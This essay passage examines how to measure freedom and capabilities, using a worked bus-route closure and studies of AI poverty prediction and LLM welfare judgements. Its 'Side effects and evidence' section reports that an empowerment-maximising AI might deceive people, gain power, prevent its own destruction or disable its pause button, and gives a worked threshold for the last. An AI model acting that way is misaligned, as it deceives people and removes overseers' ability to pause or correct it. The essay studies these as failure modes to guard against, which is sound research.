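Economists had a similar argument about how to measure the freedom that a set of options gives a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms lead to what they called the "naive principle" of counting the options:

1. All situations with only one option offer the same freedom.
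2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

If one person can only walk to work and another can only take the train, they are equally free by the first axiom. If both can then also take the bus, they are still equally free by the third axiom. Repeating this argument shows that any two sets with the same number of options offer the same freedom, and the second axiom implies that larger sets offer more.

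Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out a weakness in the rule. If someone can already travel in a blue car, it counts the offer of a red one as more freedom. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they later proposed a remedy that accounts for how similar the options are without relying on the person's preferences.

Sen objected that the rule ignores what the options are worth, so bad ones count as much as good ones. In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) give this as one of three reasons for rejecting a simple count. The other two are that counting can't compare infinite sets, and that ten ways of walking to work may offer less freedom than one way of walking and one of cycling. In their approach, an option adds nothing if the person already has one that is at least as good in every dimension, so being able to hop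 to work on one leg does not increase the freedom of someone who can walk there.

Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this criticism because it counts the conditions that people can bring about, not their ways of doing so. If the goal is to be at work, ten routes there count once. Unlike a simple count, the measure also allows for uncertainty.

However, it does not resolve Sen's objection about value. Suppose the council withdraws the help that lets Edith cook for her friends, and instead gives her access to a golf course and a casino. If she could reach two goals before, she can now reach three, and I rises from 1 bit to 1.58. The system would record a gain even if she has never wanted to golf or gamble. The change would violate London and Heidari's second condition, because Edith's new life serves her own goals less well than her old one did.

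The best defence of counting is that we may not know which option a person will prefer. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines Jill, a new graduate choosing an occupation. If everyone knew that she would choose civil engineering, it would be hard to say what the other occupations added, apart from the value of choice itself. But if she might turn out to prefer teaching, having both open is valuable to her. Foster shows that if every ordering of her preferences is equally likely, Arrow's proposed way of valuing sets of options can reduce to counting them.

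Heitzig and Potham's formula relies on a similar assumption. If ζ were 1, the sum of a person's C values would be proportional to their average success with a goal drawn at random from the list. Setting ζ to 2 rewards reliability but still treats every goal as equally likely to matter. This is reasonable for a system with no information about people, but Ben is more likely to need the clinic than an empty car park. Foster himself refers to the "profound arbitrariness" of measuring freedom by numbers alone.

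Heitzig and Potham describe how the system could use such knowledge by replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, and updating the weights as it learns. That would make the weights explicit, but the system would have to estimate people's goals, which the theory was meant to avoid. The weighting could also repeat the problem of lowered expectations. If Ben has stopped hoping to visit friends across town, a system that learns from his behaviour may give that goal little weight.

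### Side effects and evidence

Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that their objective might produce and that people might not want:

- The system might gain more power than the people it helps. If it did scientific research and shared the results, for example, it might be the only one able to understand and use some of them.
- It might give people false beliefs about one another, if true beliefs would lead them to cooperate less and reach fewer of their goals.
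- It might give someone the means to harm themselves, if it judged that they would probably not use them.
- It might shift power from some people to others, or from one period to another.
- It would usually prevent people from destroying it, and it might sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

The last effect occurs because the objective counts the system's help as part of people's power. In one worked case, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system leaves its pause button working only if it estimates that the chance of the person pressing the button at each step is below about one in eleven. A more useful system has a stronger reason to disable the button, because pausing it takes away more power.

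Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase total human power as the objective measures it, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This assumes that the measure is right. If an uneven list of goals has distorted it, a system may deceive people to raise P without increasing total human power.

Heitzig and Potham suggest several precautions against errors in the measure. The system should favour actions that score well without always taking the highest-scoring one, because a full maximiser might drive some aspect of power that the formula misses to a very bad level. Designers could also add a penalty for false beliefs, or have the system plan for the possibility that it will break down, so that people do not come to depend on it too much. They could also use the measure only as a limit, so that the system would pursue whatever task it had but could not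 take actions that lowered people's long-term power. This seems more cautious than maximising an untested measure, though the limit would still depend on the list of goals.

The evidence so far comes from toy models. For the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot was not told where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The grid had only one person, so the experiment did not test how the formula weighs one person's power against another's. The predictions about menus, confirmations and pause buttons are mathematical results about similarly simple situations, each with one person.

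Larger settings would need a good model of the world and of human behaviour, and Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in either could lead the system into "wishful thinking". In 2025 they were also unsure whether the second phase of their training method would reliably settle on a solution in complex environments. They left methods for estimating the measure at scale to a follow-up paper. They also call for tests with real people and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

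## A bus route closure judged by lost utility and by lost capabilities

Suppose a city council plans to close a bus route and can pay for taxis for only one resident. It asks an AI system who will lose most. The system considers five equally weighted dimensions: work, medical care, seeing other people, education and a safe home. It counts residents as deprived in a dimension if they could not have what that dimension covers even if they wanted to.

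Anna likes to read on the bus to work, but she owns a car and could drive everywhere she currently goes. Ben uses a wheelchair and lives alone. Steps already keep him out of his friends' homes, and the bus, which has a ramp, is his only way to reach his job and clinic. Carla has little schooling and can't get a job or a place on a course. Her husband uses the family car, so she takes the bus to see her sister and friends. The council also asks all three to rate how much the closure will hurt them, from 0 to 10.

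| Resident | Deprived now in | Loses with the bus | Score before and after | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Nothing | Nothing on the list | 0, then 0 | 6 |
| Ben | Seeing people | Work and medical care | 0.2, then 0.6 | 4 |
| Carla | Work and education | Seeing people | 0.4, then 0.6 | 1 |

### The same closure under five rules

If the council goes by what people report, Anna gets the taxis, although she is the only one who can still go everywhere without them. If it goes by the rise in each person's deprivation score, Ben gets them. Three other rules keep the capability approach but each change one choice.

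| Rule | Anna | Ben | Carla | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported loss of utility | 6 | 4 | 1 | Anna |
| Rise in deprivation score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Ben |
| The same, with a poverty cutoff of 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Ben and Carla |
| The same, with a weight of 0.6 on seeing people and no cutoff | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Carla |
| The same, with equal weights and household data | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Ben |

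With a poverty cutoff of 0.5, applied as in the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index, Ben's and Carla's scores both rise from 0 to 0.6, because both were below the cutoff before the closure. Carla's two older deprivations then count as if the closure had caused them.

If seeing people has a weight of 0.6, each of the other dimensions has a weight of 0.1. Ben's two losses then total 0.2, and Carla's one loss is 0.6. The order changes at a weight of one third. Above that, seeing people counts for more than twice as much as either work or medical care, so Carla comes first.

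In the last row, the council counts a household as deprived only if every member is. Researchers who measure persons instead of households have criticised this rule. Carla's husband has a job, finished school and drives to see his friends, so their household scores 0 before and after the closure. Carla therefore ties with Anna, and nothing in the data suggests that the council should ask Carla about the closure.

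Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the five dimensions as the only goals and ξ = 1, also ranks Ben's loss first. He goes from four goals to two, which adds 0.25 to the formula's total, where lower is better. Carla goes from three to two, which adds 0.17.

Anna is last or tied for last under every rule that counts deprivations, whatever the weights, because the closure takes nothing on the list from her. A graded questionnaire such as ICECAP could still record a small loss for her, 0.027 if her enjoyment fell by one level. Ben and Carla's order depends on the weight given to seeing people. If reasonable people disagree about whether that weight exceeds a third, Sen's intersection approach puts both Ben and Carla above Anna but does not rank them against each other.

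A utilitarian could fairly reply that the reports are bad evidence of utility. Ben may not have imagined how he will feel after a month without work, and Carla may have learned not to complain. But correcting their answers requires facts about what they can no longer do, the same facts the deprivation score uses.

### Finding out who is deprived already

Governments already use machine learning to estimate who is poor. According to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026), Togo used mobile phone data to choose who received emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a study in Afghanistan, a model that combined phone and survey data reached an AUC of 0.78, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen household the programme should reach above one it should not 78 per cent of the time. Households without a phone don't appear in phone data, and they may be the most deprived.

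The best evidence on measures like the five dimensions comes from Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*. They surveyed 528 to 5,469 people in each of four countries and, with participants' consent, matched the answers to records of their calls, texts, airtime purchases, mobile data and mobile money use. They trained models on about 2,000 features of these records and tested them on people left out of the training data.

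The correlation between predicted and actual multidimensional poverty ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, depending on the country. Even at 0.57, the predictions account for only about a third of the variation between people. The models did worse on food security (0.17 or less) and mental health (0.23 or less), and could hardly predict income. Phone records seem to reflect lasting poverty better than temporary hardship.

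In the two countries with national samples, the correlation for an index of household assets was 0.44 to 0.60 across the whole country but 0.33 to 0.51 among city residents. Part of the national accuracy probably comes from distinguishing urban from rural residents, which does not help a council whose residents all live in one city.

Combining phone records with satellite images does not remove this difference. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) reports a correlation between predicted and actual rankings of small areas of 0.756 in the countryside and 0.516 in towns. All 1,925 areas below the poverty threshold used in training were rural, which, as the paper points out, does not mean that the towns had no poor people. The best models found 86 per cent of the 25 poorest large districts but only 55 per cent of the 100 poorest small areas, and identifying poor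 individuals may be harder still.

Satellite models also tend to pull estimates towards the average. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) found that an uncorrected model made poorer regions look richer and richer regions look poorer. The paper's correction removed nearly all of this bias in regions with at least 100 survey clusters, so it works best where survey data are already plentiful.

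Another remedy is to report a range instead of one figure. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) trains a satellite model to do this, because a village just below the poverty line gets no aid if the model places it just above. The ranges are wide because the underlying errors are large, but a council could still use them to decide whom to visit, even if they are too wide for deciding who gets the taxis.

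Error rates also depend on how poverty is defined. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid. When poverty was defined by a classification of food insecurity and the model selected as many households as were poor, it missed 35 per cent of the poor households in data from Kismayo, Somalia, and 75 per cent in data from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh. When poverty was defined by poor diet, the same ranking missed 18 and 49 per cent, respectively.

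Carla would be hard to find by any of these methods. Satellite images would show that her roof is in good condition. In three of the four countries that Aiken and colleagues studied, the phone number came from the head of the household where possible. If the council did the same, the model would assess her husband instead of her, and she would tie with Anna at 0, as in the last row of the table.

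### Forecasting what each person will lose

The council also has to estimate how the closure will change each person's life, and there is much less evidence on this. Aiken and colleagues had only one round of surveys per country, so they could not test whether phone data detect changes in a person's circumstances.

A map, a timetable and the fact that Ben uses a wheelchair are enough to show that he can't get to work, so the council hardly needs a model for his case. For Carla's case, it needs to know who drives the car, and only someone in the family can tell it that.

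Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested whether four language models could predict people's life satisfaction, which is closer to the utility column, from survey profiles of people in 64 countries. The models' predictions differed from people's own ratings out of 10 by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the models did worse in poorer countries with less internet access.

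The four models also gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had, although this was strongly associated with satisfaction in the survey. This is unpromising for inferring capabilities from a language model, because felt freedom is the questionnaire item closest to Sen's idea of capability.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 people. Within an income group, people's own well-being ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, while the models' predictions had one of between 0.86 and 1.64. The models therefore understated the spread among people with similar incomes by 24 to 60 per cent.

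The same models got the broad pattern right, predicting higher satisfaction for people with higher incomes and more variation among the poor than among most of the better off. They could therefore help a council compare districts, but they would miss many people whose lives differ from what their profiles suggest, such as a woman in a comfortable home who can't go out.

Powdthavee also tested something close to the council's question by giving Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 people and changing only their income, through all ten positions on the scale. Predicted satisfaction rose strongly with income, but nobody can check these predictions, because each person had only one income at the time of the survey. Nobody can check a forecast of Carla's life without the bus either, at least until the council closes the route and somebody visits her.

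### Weighing one loss against another

The council might skip the five dimensions and ask a language model whose loss is worse, for example by having it put a price on each inconvenience. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models to accept or refuse money on a user's behalf in return for walking, waiting, hunger or pain. Mixtral refused 1,000 euros for a 10-kilometre walk, while Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted modest sums for any inconvenience. The price of Ben's journey would therefore depend on which model the council used.

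*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found similar disagreement about compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries, and some models' answers depended more on wording than others'. The paper takes no position on whether an hour should be worth more where wages are higher. If it should, and the council applied the same reasoning within the city, Anna's hour could count for more than Carla's, because Carla has no wage.

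*Utility Engineering* (2025) argued that large models have fairly coherent values, from which researchers can calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. It reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States, although the model may deny this when asked directly. A council that relied on such a model would be using weights that nobody had chosen or announced.

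These weights also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made five models choose between pairs of 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a given region or receiving a million dollars. The models made these choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for a typical pair, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model most sensitive to context.

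Starting from equal weights, Carla overtakes Ben once seeing people counts for more than twice as much as work or medical care. The experiment did not include losses like theirs, but if the rates between them also shifted by a factor of 2.47, the taxis could go to a different person depending on whether the model was writing a report or a press release.

#### Ranking people in need

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on data from real households in St. Louis, where services for homeless people rank households by need. The models received the answers that single adults, families and young people had given to an official questionnaire. They compared households two at a time, and an algorithm turned the comparisons into a ranking. When the same model ranked the same households twice, the two rankings correlated at between 0.03 and 0.48. The models'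 rankings correlated with the official scores at between −0.20 and 0.22.

The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, because the researchers kept the confidential answers on their own computers. They also tested larger models, including GPT-4, on ten published pairs of households. Much like members of the public, these models sometimes chose the household at greater risk and sometimes the one more likely to do well. The choice resembles the one between Carla, who was more deprived before the closure, and Ben, who loses more from it.

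Comparing people in pairs can also produce a circle, as when a model puts Ben above Carla, Carla above Anna, and Anna above Ben. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted such circles in comparisons of homeless households and of emergency patients, using a measure that is 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a large group, the measure is about 1 minus four times the share of trios that form a circle, so it is about 0.6 if a tenth of them do.

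A model can avoid circles and still rank people differently on the next run. Of the three small models tested, Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs. Comparing more pairs made the rankings more stable but did not make circles less frequent. Pokharel and colleagues object that when a ranking has many circles, a person's place depends on how the algorithm happens to break them.

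A ranking based on scores can't be circular. If a model only records whether each resident can reach a clinic or a friend, the ranking can be done with ordinary arithmetic that anyone can check. But an error in the records could still change the result. If the model wrongly recorded that Ben could get to his clinic, his score would rise by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and he would tie with Carla.

#### Agreement with human judgements

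Larger studies of agreement give mixed results. *UtilityBench* (2026) asked 25 people and a set of language models to judge how serious the consequences of errors by AI systems would be. The two rankings of 1,500 cases had a correlation of 0.71, and agreement improved as the researchers pooled more judgements. That correlation is the most encouraging figure here, but it measures agreement about how serious events are, not about which of two people has the stronger claim.

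Claims are harder to judge when people's own choices play a part. Suppose Ben could have moved next door to his job last year and decided not to. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, presented 19 model configurations with pairs of patients who needed the same scarce treatment, one of whom had smoked, drunk heavily, taken drugs or eaten badly. Models and people gave that patient almost the same rating for responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But most people gave a kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random, on the grounds that deciding by behaviour was unfair. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring their choices closer to people's.

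An earlier study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. It found that models rarely expressed indecision about who should get a kidney, even when they could toss a coin, and often departed from human priorities. The later study set the two patients apart by behaviour, so the models may have been refusing to use that particular reason. The earlier study also found that light further training on a few examples often brought a model closer to human decisions. A council could do this, but it would first have to collect decisions its residents accept.

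People also do not simply add up gains and losses. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 87 per cent of participants were willing to give up some total well-being for a more equal result. Participants were also more cautious with other people's lives than with their own, and the paper suggests that AI systems deciding for others should be cautious too. Most residents would probably be surprised if their council gave Anna the taxis because 6 is more than 4.

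### Objections and replies

#### Intrusive data

Anna voluntarily reports her loss as one number. To score Ben and Carla, the council must know about his body and her marriage. Aiken and colleagues found that calls and texts alone predict poverty almost as well as all types of phone data combined, so a model could do without mobile money records. That would protect privacy only partly, because call records also show where people go.

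The researchers in St. Louis protected people's answers by keeping them off company servers, so they had to use weaker models. The general list of goals in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would make some personal data unnecessary, but the system would still need to know that Ben uses a wheelchair.

For a single bus route, the council could send each regular passenger five yes-or-no questions about what they could still do without the bus. It would not need to know why Carla can't use the car, but it would have to ask her privately, since her husband might otherwise answer for her.

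#### Gaming

If the council goes by reported utility, Anna can improve her chances by answering 10, and nobody can prove that she is exaggerating. The council can more easily check whether a clinic is within reach of Ben's house, though he could still hide that a neighbour offers him lifts.

The poverty cutoff lets some residents gain more than others from the same lie. A resident whose true score after the closure is 0.4 falls below the cutoff and is counted as 0, but falsely claiming one more deprivation raises the counted score to 0.6. A resident with a true score of 0.2 gains nothing from the same claim. Without a cutoff, a false claim adds 0.2 for everyone, which is a good reason to leave the cutoff out when the score decides who gets help.

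Officials can also manipulate the result. A council that wanted to show the closure did little harm could use household data, which would hide Carla's loss. Publishing the rule before collecting the data would make this harder.

#### Paternalism

Carla says the closure will hardly hurt her, but her deprivation score indicates greater harm. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, warn that a system meant to help people flourish can push them towards values they don't share. They distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them pursue their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

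Nussbaum would reply that offering Carla taxis imposes nothing on her, as she can turn them down. But the council has money for only one person. If it reserves the taxis for Carla because of a score, Ben, who told the council he needed them more than she does, may go without, and her right to refuse does not help him. The council should therefore explain the offer to Carla and ask whether she would use the taxis before it ranks anyone. If she still says she would not, it has a good reason to offer them to Ben.

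#### Who chooses the dimensions

Someone chose to include a safe home on the list and leave out leisure. The VI-SPDAT, the questionnaire in the St. Louis study, shows how much such choices matter. According to Pokharel and colleagues, more than a thousand North American communities have used some version of it to rank homeless people. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that in Los Angeles, White clients tended to score higher than others, and researchers found that the scores did not accurately measure vulnerability. The city's housing authority has adopted a revised version and now uses the score to decide eligibility for help rather than priority.

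The reply is that people could find this fault because they could examine the questions and scores. Pokharel and colleagues tried to identify the answers that most influenced the language models' rankings, and found that these answers changed from one run to the next. Residents can't argue with criteria that change every time in the way they can argue with a list of five dimensions.

An AI system also doesn't have to choose the list of capabilities. Lundgard recommends a participatory, democratic process for applying capabilities in machine learning. For the bus route, the council could hold a public meeting to settle the dimensions and weights before anyone knows how they will rank the passengers. People who dislike the outcome will still object, but the council can show them how it reached its decision.

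#### People who value what the list leaves out

Anna might say that the list is biased against her, because reading on the bus was her only hour to herself each day and she will now spend it driving. If the council added leisure as a sixth dimension, each dimension would have a weight of one sixth. If it also agreed that Anna had become deprived in leisure, she and Carla would tie with losses of one sixth each, and Ben's loss would be two sixths. Anna's last place therefore depends on which dimensions the list includes.

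If the council counted every possible goal, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes, reading on a bus would count, but so would thousands of goals that Anna has never thought of.

A more modest answer is to leave a blank space under the five questions where residents can name a loss the list does not cover. If one person mentions reading, the council can consider that loss individually, but if two hundred do, it has grounds to add leisure to the list before it reviews the next route.
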